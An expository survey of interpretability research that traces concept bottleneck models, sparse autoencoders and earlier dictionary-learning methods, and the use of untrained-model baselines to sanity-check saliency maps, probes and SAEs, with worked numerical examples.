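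Sparse transformers and concept bottlenecks make different parts of a network readable. A bottleneck model shows which concepts led to its answer, but its first stage is still an ordinary network, so a radiologist can't see why it reported a bone spur. In a sparse transformer, a researcher can trace the computation from the input onwards, but has to work out what each neuron means.

Gao and colleagues also ran a test much like rounding a bottleneck's scores. They replaced every value in a circuit with one of two numbers, "off" or "on", and measured how much worse the circuit performed. Many circuits still worked, though the results were noisy. Some failures were harmless, such as that of a neuron with three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Two values can't represent all three levels, but the neuron still tracks only nesting.

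A model could pass this test and still have leakage in the XAI sense, because Gao and colleagues choose each cut-off to preserve performance. In the crow example, a cut-off of 0.75 would keep the model working perfectly, but the neuron would detect crows rather than black wings. Concept labels prevent this because they determine which scores should count as "present".

### Bottlenecks built from a model's own features

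Since 2024, several groups have built bottlenecks from concepts that a network has already learned, so they do not need to write a list in advance. They extract the concepts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that mechanistic interpretability researchers popularized. Rao and colleagues took a first step in 2024 by using the hidden layer of an SAE as the bottleneck.

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) train an SAE on an image classifier. For each of its neurons, they show a multimodal language model ten images that activate the neuron and ten that don't. The language model proposes a name for the concept, then labels whether it appears in each of up to 1,000 images. Because the name is only a guess about what the neuron does, they use these labels to train a new bottleneck. When all models were limited to the same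 number of concepts per decision, theirs were consistently more accurate than earlier bottleneck models.

They take leakage seriously, and cite a 2023 result that replacing the concepts with random words can give similar accuracy. Their main defence is to limit how many concepts contribute to each decision. They also spread the labelled images across classes so that a concept doesn't become a substitute for a class. The limit leaves less room for hidden information and shortens explanations, but it can't detect leakage within a single score. The crow model, for example, uses only one concept, and its answer consists entirely of leaked information.

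*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) also starts from an SAE, then rebuilds each image's representation as a weighted sum of a few named concepts and discards the remainder. Its average accuracy across 11 image classification tasks was 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on the full representation and 85.72% for an earlier bottleneck. Hybrid models let information bypass the concepts, and discarding the remainder prevents this. But the weights on the concepts can still take any value, so the high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the concepts only for what their names mean.

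Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, used a bottleneck to address two shortcomings of SAEs. Only 19% of the 65,536 neurons in an SAE trained on an image model scored above average both for matching a nameable concept and for steering a second model's output towards it. The SAE also lacked between 27% and 45% of the concepts in two lists made for the kind of images it was trained on. The researchers removed the least useful neurons and added a small bottleneck for user-chosen concepts, which raised the interpretability score by 32.1% and the steering score by 14.5% on average. The steering score shows whether a neuron has the effect its name suggests, but a neuron can score well and still carry other information.

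XAI researchers have also extended bottlenecks to language models. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) derive designs from a few formal requirements and report that the resulting language models perform as well as comparable opaque ones. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from how people design models. Gao and colleagues did find such a trade-off, but they imposed a much stricter constraint, on every weight in the network. Barbiero and colleagues require that only the concepts affect the output, which rules out unnamed side routes like those in the hybrid bird model. The crow model would still meet this requirement, because its answer depends only on the score for black wings, so their separate requirement that model and user agree on what each concept means is also essential.

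### Neglect followed by borrowing

The defining feature of a concept bottleneck is that its neurons are trained to match concepts that a person has named. Softmax linear units and weight-sparse transformers don't have this feature, so research on them neglected the concept bottleneck rather than reinvented it. Gao and colleagues cite no work on concept bottlenecks in their paper about building interpretable models, which appeared five years after Koh and colleagues' paper on concept bottlenecks. The two lines of work share one source, a 2021 paper by Wong, Santurkar and Madry on networks whose final layer has few connections. Gao and colleagues cite it and thank Santurkar for discussions, and De Santis and colleagues use its training method for the last stage of their bottleneck.

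The on/off test comes closer to reinvention. Gao and colleagues credit the worry behind it to *causal scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of a network, published on the AI Alignment Forum in 2022, a year after the leakage studies. The references don't show whether anyone involved knew of those studies. The test also had a different purpose, which was to find out whether an explanation of a neuron has to account for how strongly the neuron fires.

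The recent combinations openly build on earlier work, and most of the borrowing has been from mechanistic interpretability into XAI. De Santis et al., Gong et al. and Kulkarni et al. all cite both literatures and present their work mainly as improving XAI methods or tools for image models. Espinosa Zarlenga also draws on mechanistic interpretability to defend leakage. In this account, researchers who study SAEs accept that a network's representations mix many things and try to confine each concept to a known place, while bottleneck researchers have tried to eliminate the mixing. That paper and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* both appeared in 2026 at ICML, which had published the original concept bottleneck paper in 2020.

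## Sparse autoencoders and earlier concept dictionaries

Several of the newest concept bottlenecks take their concepts from the *dictionary* of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the learned set of directions from which the SAE rebuilds each activation. Mechanistic interpretability researchers made SAEs popular in 2023, but neuroscientists had used dictionary learning since the 1990s, and NLP and XAI researchers had already used it to interpret neural networks.

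### Three directions in two dimensions

Suppose two neurons in a skin-image network have to record three things that may appear next to a mole: a ruler, a hair or an ink mark. There are too few neurons for each to have its own. But if neurons can take negative values, the network can spread three directions evenly around the plane, 120 degrees apart:

ruler = (1, 0)  hair = (−0.5, 0.87)  ink = (−0.5, −0.87)

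This is superposition, and it makes the first neuron *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

An SAE has to find the three directions from the activations alone, without labels. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this version:

c = max(0, Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Here *x* is the activation, and each row of *M* is a direction of length one. The first line measures how far the activation reaches along each direction, adds an offset *b*, and replaces negative results with zero. The second line adds up the directions in the amounts *c*, which gives the reconstruction x̂. Training looks for the *M* and *b* that minimize

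‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the coefficients, and α sets its size.

Suppose training has found the three directions above, with *b* = 0. A photograph with a large ruler has the activation (2, 0), which measures 2, −1 and −1 along the three directions. The coefficients are therefore (2, 0, 0), and the reconstruction is exact. The coefficients (3, 1, 1) would also give (2, 0), because the three directions add up to zero. But with α = 0.1, the loss is 0.2 for (2, 0, 0) and 0.5 for (3, 1, 1), so the penalty favours the explanation with one concept.

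A photograph with both a ruler and a hair has the activation (0.5, 0.87), whose dot products with the three concept directions are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The SAE identifies the right two concepts but at half their strength, so the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43). Superposition works well only when concepts rarely occur together. A slower method that searches for the best coefficients for each photograph could find (1, 1, 0), which reconstructs this activation exactly.

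### Sparse codes for images and words

The slower method is *sparse coding*. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it in 1996 to look for a dictionary that could rebuild each small patch of a natural photograph from a few of its elements. The elements they found were short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the patterns that excite cells in the visual cortex. Olshausen and Field proposed that the brain's neurons are themselves a sparse code for images. SAE researchers instead assume that a network's neurons are mixtures of the elements in an underlying sparse code.

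Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, applied sparse coding to word embeddings. The word "tie" has a single vector, although it can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. They argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the separate senses, which lie in "linear superposition". They learned a dictionary of about 2,000 directions, which they called *discourse atoms*, and wrote each word's vector as a sum of five. The dictionary was *overcomplete*, meaning it had more directions than the embedding had dimensions. *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017) explains that the clothing senses of "tie" and "bow" should both lie near an atom for clothing. The method recognized English word senses about as well as a competent non-native speaker, and better than clustering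 did.

*SPINE* (2017) used an autoencoder for the same purpose. Its loss, which *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) writes out, contains the same squared reconstruction error as an SAE's. Two further terms keep each coefficient from being active too often and push its values towards 0 or 1. *SPINE* also reports an *intrusion test*, in which crowd workers saw several words that score high on one dimension and one that doesn't, and had to find the odd one out. The workers did better with SPINE's dimensions than with those of earlier embeddings.

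Four years later, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues brought sparse coding to language models in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). They learned one dictionary for all 12 layers of BERT and found directions for word senses, for runs of adjectives and, to their surprise, for unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)". One direction responded to "left" as a verb. By the fourth layer, its coefficient alone distinguished the verb from other uses with an F1 score of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a copy of BERT trained for the task. They used the XAI method LIME to find which words in a sentence activated a direction.

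### Finding an image classifier's concepts

In XAI, the motive was a limitation of TCAV, which can only test concepts that an analyst has thought of and collected pictures for. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), which Been Kim co-wrote, introduced a method called ACE to find the concepts automatically:

1. ACE cuts the images of a class, such as police vans, into segments.
2. It runs the segments through a network and clusters their activations.
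3. It discards segments that don't fit their cluster. Nearly every photograph of a police van shows asphalt, so asphalt forms a cluster, but a patch of grass from a single photograph drops out.
4. It computes a TCAV score for each remaining cluster.

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, points out that the centre of each cluster serves as the concept vector. But clustering assigns every segment to exactly one concept. In the earlier ruler example, the activation (3, 2) came from one unit of ruler, (1, 0), and two units of light, (1, 1). A clustering method has to assign it to either ruler or light.

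Matrix factorization can represent an activation as a mixture of concepts. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) replaced ACE's clustering with matrix factorization and called the resulting method ICE. Because the concepts add up to an approximation of the original activation, an analyst can measure how much the explanation leaves out. Non-negative matrix factorization, which allows no negative numbers in the directions or coefficients, performed best of the factorizations they compared, both on computed measures and in tests with people.

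*CRAFT* (2022) also uses non-negative factorization and describes it as learning "a dictionary of Concept Activation Vectors". For a new image, the method keeps the dictionary fixed and solves for the coefficients. It can also repeat the factorization in an earlier layer to break a concept into simpler ones.

These methods are similar to an SAE but differ in the number of directions. CRAFT's factorization is low-rank, so it summarizes the activations with relatively few concepts, whereas SAE researchers expected far more concepts than neurons. CRAFT also couldn't represent the ruler, hair and ink directions, because two of them contain negative numbers.

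### What the SAE papers of 2023 added

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported early SAE results on the AI Alignment Forum. Two longer papers followed within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 50 million activations from small Pythia language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic used 8 billion activations from a one-layer model. The layer they studied had 512 neurons, and their largest dictionary had 131,072 directions.

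Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary methods before choosing the SAE. They chose it partly because it could handle large amounts of data. They also worried that a stronger method might recover information that the language model itself couldn't access, whereas an SAE computes its coefficients in one step, much as a layer of the model does. During training, the team reset directions that had stopped activating so that these could represent poorly reconstructed activations.

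One neuron in their model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Most of the SAE's features were easier to interpret, and some were unexpected. A dictionary of 512 features had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, that feature split into three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they found that it responded to base64 that decodes into ordinary text.

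Features were also more consistent between models than neurons were. When the researchers trained a second model from a different random start, the typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in that model, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron.

Cunningham and colleagues focused on measuring interpretability automatically. GPT-4 described each feature from text that activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activations on other text. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. SAE features scored higher than neurons, random directions and two older factorization methods in the early layers, but the advantage almost disappeared by the last layer. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so many of the descriptions were poor. The reconstructions also lost information,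 and replacing one layer's activations with them in the smaller Pythia model raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

Cunningham and colleagues used the same direction to detect a feature and to reconstruct it, while Bricken and colleagues allowed the two directions to differ. When Nanda repeated Bricken and colleagues' experiment, the typical cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.5. Nanda's explanation was that the detecting direction has to avoid interference from similar features, whereas the reconstructing direction only has to represent the feature. This is Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filter and pattern, and concept vector researchers had already settled whether one direction should serve both purposes.

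### Which predecessors they cite

| Earlier work | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding in neuroscience | Yes | Yes, and Olshausen commented on a draft |
| Arora and colleagues | No | Yes |
| SPINE | No | Yes |
| Yun and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| ACE, ICE and CRAFT | No | Not in the discussion of related work |

Both papers explicitly extend sparse coding. Bricken and colleagues write that their decomposition "is not new" and identify it as a standard matrix factorization. They put more emphasis on their overcomplete dictionary, which they say makes the problem very different from similar work, but Arora and colleagues had already used an overcomplete dictionary in 2016. Bricken and colleagues also describe Yun and colleagues' dictionary for BERT as undercomplete, although Yun and colleagues write that it typically has more directions than dimensions.

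Neither account mentions the XAI work on images. The references don't show whether the researchers knew of it, but the researchers had contact with people who did. Martin Wattenberg, one of TCAV's authors, commented on a draft of the Anthropic paper. That paper also cites the leakage study by Mahinpei and colleagues as evidence that forcing a network to separate its features can make some of them more entangled.

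In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) connect the two histories by tracing a line from TCAV through ACE, ICE and CRAFT to SAEs. They then learn one dictionary for several image models at once. Its shared directions alone explained 54% of the variation in the models' representations, and adding directions specific to each model raised this only to 60%.

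### Superposition, polysemanticity and entanglement

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that mechanistic interpretability researchers had given new names to an old problem. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had described "entangled" representations in 2012, and a large literature on disentangling them followed. Arora and colleagues later wrote about superposition in the vectors of polysemous words. When Olah and colleagues discussed polysemantic neurons in 2017 and 2020, they hardly mentioned research on entanglement. Casper thought that Olah's team knew this research, and he found their later discussion of it much more thorough. But he argued that the new terms had led two groups to work on the same problem in isolation.

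Some readers replied that different names for the same idea are normal in science and can preserve useful differences in perspective. They asked for an older paper on entanglement that made the same points with similar experiments. That is a reasonable standard for showing reinvention, but Casper answered that separate vocabularies cause confusion and redundant work, which is a different complaint.

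Bricken and colleagues distinguish the terms for a more technical reason. Disentanglement research usually looks for as many factors as a representation has dimensions, whereas superposition implies that there are more factors than dimensions. If that is right, giving each dimension a single meaning would force the network to discard features.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a network with two neurons represents only rulers and hairs, along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both concepts, so the representation is entangled and the neurons are polysemantic. But rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each concept its own axis, so there is no superposition. No choice of axes can do the same for the three directions for rulers, hairs and ink marks, because two neurons allow only two axes.

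Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with one neuron that is either on or off. Four features, A to D, occur equally often, and each predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's word with certainty but otherwise has to guess among three words. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. This result helped persuade Anthropic's researchers to stop trying to design networks without polysemantic neurons, as they had with softmax linear units, and to decompose trained networks instead.

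The older term "distributed representation" is ambiguous in a similar way. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which neurons represent objects that each have one of four shapes and one of four colours. Eight neurons are enough if each stands for one shape or colour, and a later neuron can then detect red objects with a single connection. Four neurons are also enough, because their 2⁴ = 16 on-off patterns can each stand for one object. However, a later neuron then generally can't select a colour by a weighted sum. Olah calls the eight-neuron scheme composition and the four-neuron scheme superposition. He doesn't claim novelty and asks readers for earlier work that draws the distinction.

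The terms therefore don't all mean the same thing. "Entangled" and "polysemantic" mean nearly the same thing when they describe individual neurons, and Casper had good reason to ask for more engagement with the older research. Superposition is a narrower hypothesis about why neurons are polysemantic. Its main predecessor is the work on word senses, which used about 2,000 directions in a space with far fewer dimensions. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers called that work the earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks that they knew of.

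*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of examples. Under this definition, a neuron that fires for tigers and cars represents one concept, the set of everything that activates it, even though people have no word for that set. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic therefore depends on which human concepts an analyst compares it with. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) combines ideas from both sides of the dispute. It argues that networks trained to classify recover the underlying features in linearly mixed form, and that sparse coding can then separate them.

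### Losing to simple probes

Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that SAEs are in effect probes trained without labels, and that many criticisms of probing also apply to them, particularly the lack of causal evidence and the assumption that features are linear and sparse. In 2025, researchers raised a practical objection based on direct comparisons between SAEs and ordinary probes.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on SAE features with ordinary methods on 113 data sets. They chose conditions in which a good dictionary ought to help, such as very few labelled examples, wrong labels, or test data that differ from the training data. The SAE probes did better on some data sets, but an analyst who could choose between them and the ordinary methods did no better overall than one who had only the ordinary methods.

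In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for a safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of requests missing from its training data. Probes on SAE features did clearly worse on these new kinds, and training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team deprioritized basic research on SAEs, though it kept them as a tool, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. These results fit AxBench's findings on steering and preceded the team's wider move to "pragmatic" interpretability.

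The comparison favours probes in one respect, since a probe learns from labels for the concept being tested, while an SAE has to have found that concept among thousands of others. But Yun and colleagues had written in 2021 that probes can't reveal structure beyond what researchers already expect. Nobody would have trained a probe for base64 that decodes into text, for example. The negative results are a strong reason not to use SAEs to detect a known concept when labels are available, but a much weaker reason not to use them to search for unknown concepts.

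### Concept cones

Very different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well, so without labels it is hard to tell whether an SAE has found the right directions. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) propose using concept bottlenecks as a partial check. Fel had earlier led the work on CRAFT.

They first put the unsupervised methods into one formula, A ≈ ZD. Each row of *A* is the activation for one image, each row of *D* is a concept direction, and *Z* contains the coefficients. The methods differ only in their constraints:

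| Method | Constraint |
|---|---|
| ACE | Each activation uses exactly one direction |
| ICE | The directions are at right angles |
| CRAFT | *Z* and *D* contain no negative numbers |
| SAE | A trained encoder computes *Z*, in which few coefficients are above zero |

The entry for ICE is misleading, because the ICE paper recommended the same constraint that CRAFT uses. Otherwise, the table shows that the XAI methods and SAEs differ little mathematically.

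A concept bottleneck also has one direction per concept, namely the weights with which it detects the concept, and its scores are never negative. Both kinds of model therefore define a *cone*, which is the set of all points that one can reach by adding up their directions in positive or zero amounts. The cone of (1, 0) and (1, 1), for instance, is a wedge of 45 degrees. Rocchi and colleagues measure *coverage*, which is roughly how much of the bottleneck's directions an SAE can rebuild from its own. They also measure how much of the variation in the bottleneck's concept scores (R²) a linear function of the SAE's features can predict. As a control, they ran the same tests with an untrained SAE:

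| Image model and data | Coverage, trained | Coverage, untrained | R², trained | R², untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

The untrained SAE has much better coverage in both cases, and the three directions for ruler, hair and ink suggest why. They spread so widely that adding positive amounts of them can reach every point in the plane, so their coverage would be perfect for any concept. Rocchi and colleagues therefore warn against relying on coverage alone. R² does distinguish the trained SAE from the untrained one, but only by a small margin on the bird data.

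Coverage can also mislead because it treats a bottleneck's weights as the concept's direction. In the ruler photographs, an SAE with the directions (1, 0) for rulers and (1, 1) for light would reconstruct every activation exactly. But the best ruler detector is (1, −1), which lies outside the cone of these two directions. The closest point in the cone is (1, 0), whose squared length is half that of the detector, so coverage would be only 0.5. The score can therefore be low even when the SAE has found the right pattern, because the bottleneck has learned a filter.

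SAEs and bottlenecks learn the same kind of geometric object, but not necessarily the same concepts. When Rocchi and colleagues matched each SAE feature to its closest bottleneck concept and compared the 20 most active on each image, trained SAEs had F1 scores of only about 0.05 to 0.17. Some of this disagreement is expected, because an SAE learns whatever helps reconstruct an activation, while a bottleneck contains only the concepts that somebody chose to label.

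## Random baselines: checking explanations against untrained models

Rocchi and colleagues found that their coverage score meant little only because they also computed it for an untrained SAE. XAI researchers made this kind of control a standard test in 2018. If a method gives much the same explanation for a trained network as for one with random weights, the explanation can't depend on anything the network has learned. Researchers training probes on language models ran into the same problem around the same time, and SAE researchers ran into it again in 2025.

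### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests. In the *model parameter randomization test*, they compute a saliency map for an image, replace the weights of the network's last layer with random numbers, and compute the map again. They then randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained layer is left. In the *data randomization test*, they shuffle the labels of the training images, train a new network until it has memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. In both tests, the maps should differ substantially.

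The plain gradient and GradCAM both passed. GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer to make a coarse heatmap. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps together, both failed.

Guided Backprop computes a gradient from the output back to the pixels, but sets negative values to zero at each neuron on the way. This gives cleaner pictures. The mole network shows what it can lose. For a mole with darkness 1 and raggedness 2, the gradient at the two hidden neurons is (2, −1). Guided Backprop replaces the −1 with 0, so only the first neuron contributes to the map. Now suppose that randomizing the last layer changes its weights from 2 and −1 to 0.5 and −3:

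| Last layer | Plain gradient (darkness, raggedness) | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Random | (3.5, −2.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The plain gradient for raggedness changes sign. Guided Backprop gives both inputs equal scores each time, so the two pictures are identical once the scores are rescaled for display. In a network this small, random weights with different signs would have changed the map. For large networks, Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis which found that Guided Backprop partly reconstructs the input image. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no model.

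The first version of the paper reported that randomization had no effect on Guided Backprop's maps. Adebayo and colleagues later corrected this. Randomizing the lower layers does distort the maps, although the map from a completely random network still looks much like the input.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. A viewer who sees only how bright each pixel is would probably take the maps from before and after randomization for the same explanation.

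This work came from Google Brain, where many of Chris Olah's colleagues had stopped trusting saliency maps by around 2018. Been Kim co-wrote it and also co-developed TCAV, whose significance test follows similar reasoning.

### Maps of medical images

Adebayo and colleagues illustrated the stakes with CT scans. An explanation that stays the same when diagnoses are assigned to the scans at random cannot show how scans relate to diagnoses. Other researchers had already built Guided Backprop into a system for finding shadows in ultrasound images. Edge-like maps are especially risky in medicine because they outline a lung or tumour whether or not the network used it, and a doctor may take the outline as a sign that the network agrees.

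In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021), Nishanth Arun and colleagues tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays. They checked whether the maps located the abnormality, changed when the weights were randomized, and stayed consistent between separately trained networks. Every method failed at least one test.

### Objections to the test

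*A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) raised the first objection before the full paper appeared. It responded to a shorter workshop version, which had criticised integrated gradients, a method Sundararajan and Taly had helped develop. The workshop version compared maps by rank correlation, which measures whether two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance, and it ignored the signs of the scores. In a typical image of a handwritten digit, nearly 80% of the pixels are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives all of these pixels a score of zero, whatever the network, and this alone makes the correlation high.

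When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random, which is roughly what multiplying one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. The full paper, published four months later, reports results with and without signs. Sundararajan and Taly also accept that people look at pictures rather than numbers and that careless visualizations lose information, so the two sides hardly disagree about the risk of misleading viewers.

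Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the comparison with a random network because of the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a sensible map highlights it for a trained network and may well do so for a random one. They designed tasks in which the correct map for the trained network would differ from the map for a random one. One task pairs two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. Guided Backprop highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods. Their evidence consists of example maps, which can easily mislead the eye, but they knew what a correct map should highlight.

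Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems:

- *Noise passes.* A method that ignored the network and coloured pixels at random would get a near-perfect score, because its maps before and after randomization would be unrelated. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives the plain gradient an unfair advantage.
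- *Randomizing from the top leaves a lot in place.* If the lower layers don't respond to the grass around a golf ball, no later layer can respond to it either. A faithful map will therefore show the grass as irrelevant both before and after the later layers are randomized.

They also ran a different kind of test, blurring parts of an image and measuring the effect on the output. Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) predicted these effects much better than the plain gradient. Binder had helped develop LRP, so he had a stake in the result, but the argument about noise is mathematical and anyone can check it.

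In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) repaired the test by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image to reduce noise, and by randomizing the network from the bottom up. Gradient-based methods did worse after this averaging, as Binder and colleagues would expect. But the largest gap between methods, on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 for another. The noise that averaging removes therefore seems to explain only a small part of the differences between methods. Their second repair measures whether the map becomes more disordered when the whole network is random, instead of comparing maps with each other.

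None of these critics disputes that an explanation should depend on the model. Failing the test badly is a reason to distrust a method, but passing it proves very little, and the test is a poor way to rank methods.

XAI researchers still use the randomization test. *Quantus*, a software library for evaluating explanations, includes the original test and both repairs. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) used the library to check a new method. When layers were randomized cumulatively, the correlations between old and new maps ranged from −0.18 to 0.30, which is a good result. But randomizing one particular layer by itself left a correlation of 0.92.

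### Random embeddings and control tasks

The same doubt arose in NLP about probes. A probe that can read parts of speech from a network's activations does not necessarily show that the network has learned grammar. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite work by Zhang and Bowman in 2018 and by Wieting and Kiela in 2019 that raised this problem. In carelessly designed experiments, probes often seemed to find more in random embeddings than in trained ones.

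A random network turns the same word into similar numbers each time. A probe with enough training examples can therefore memorize that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, in which case the probe has learned the grammar itself rather than found it in the network.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced *control tasks* in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always be class 7 and "eat" always class 2. No network could have learned these labels from text, so a probe can only get them right by memorizing them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

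Suppose one probe gets 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the control task, while a simpler probe gets 96% and 70%. The first is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 26 for the second. The simpler probe gives better evidence about the network because it is much less able to memorize.

Testing a probe on a random network shows how much the probe can get from the input and the architecture. A control task randomizes the labels instead of the network, which shows how much the probe can learn by itself.

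### SAEs on transformers that have learned nothing

SAEs need such a control for the same reason. Bricken and colleagues had included one in *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023. They trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with random weights, and the resulting features scored clearly lower on interpretability than features from the trained transformer.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models, on copies with randomized weights, and on the models as they were before any training. As a further control, they gave each word new random numbers every time it occurred, so that there were no consistent patterns to find.

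A language model described 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, using text that activated them. It then read text with certain words marked and judged which marks fitted each description. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control with inconsistent words scored close to 0.5. In small models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with the earlier result for one layer.

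The features themselves differed in how widely their activation was spread over different words, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A feature that fires only on "Monday" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight words has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the random models it stayed lower, and most features responded to one or a few words. A description like "fires on the word Monday" is easy to write and check, so it gets a high score even though it doesn't show that the model has learned anything.

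But why should a random network have tidy features at all? One explanation is that it passes on structure that is already in the text. Take the three directions for ruler, hair and ink from the section on SAEs, and let a layer with arbitrary weights turn each activation (x, y) into (x + y, y):

| Concept | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Hair | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0.37, 0.87) |
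| Ink | (−0.5, −0.87) | (−1.37, −0.87) |

The three directions remain, and a photograph with only one of the objects still lies along one of them. An SAE could find them again even though the layer has learned nothing. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make activations sparser than their inputs. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

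### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and instead randomized either the SAE's encoder, which decides when each feature is active, or its decoder, which holds the directions. They built three handicapped versions:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the directions are random and never change.
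- In the *frozen encoder*, the patterns that activate each feature are random, and training sets only the threshold and the decoder.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions may move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

They trained these on Google's Gemma 2 2B and compared them with normal SAEs. The handicapped versions scored slightly lower on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing with the single best feature (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly higher on editing (0.73 against 0.72). In the editing test, they changed one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checked that others, such as the language people speak there, stayed the same.

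These headline figures take the best handicapped version for each measure. The separate results for one common SAE design are less even:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single handicapped version matches the trained SAE on every measure. The versions with strictly frozen parts are clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Across the models and layers tested, the trained SAE is significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

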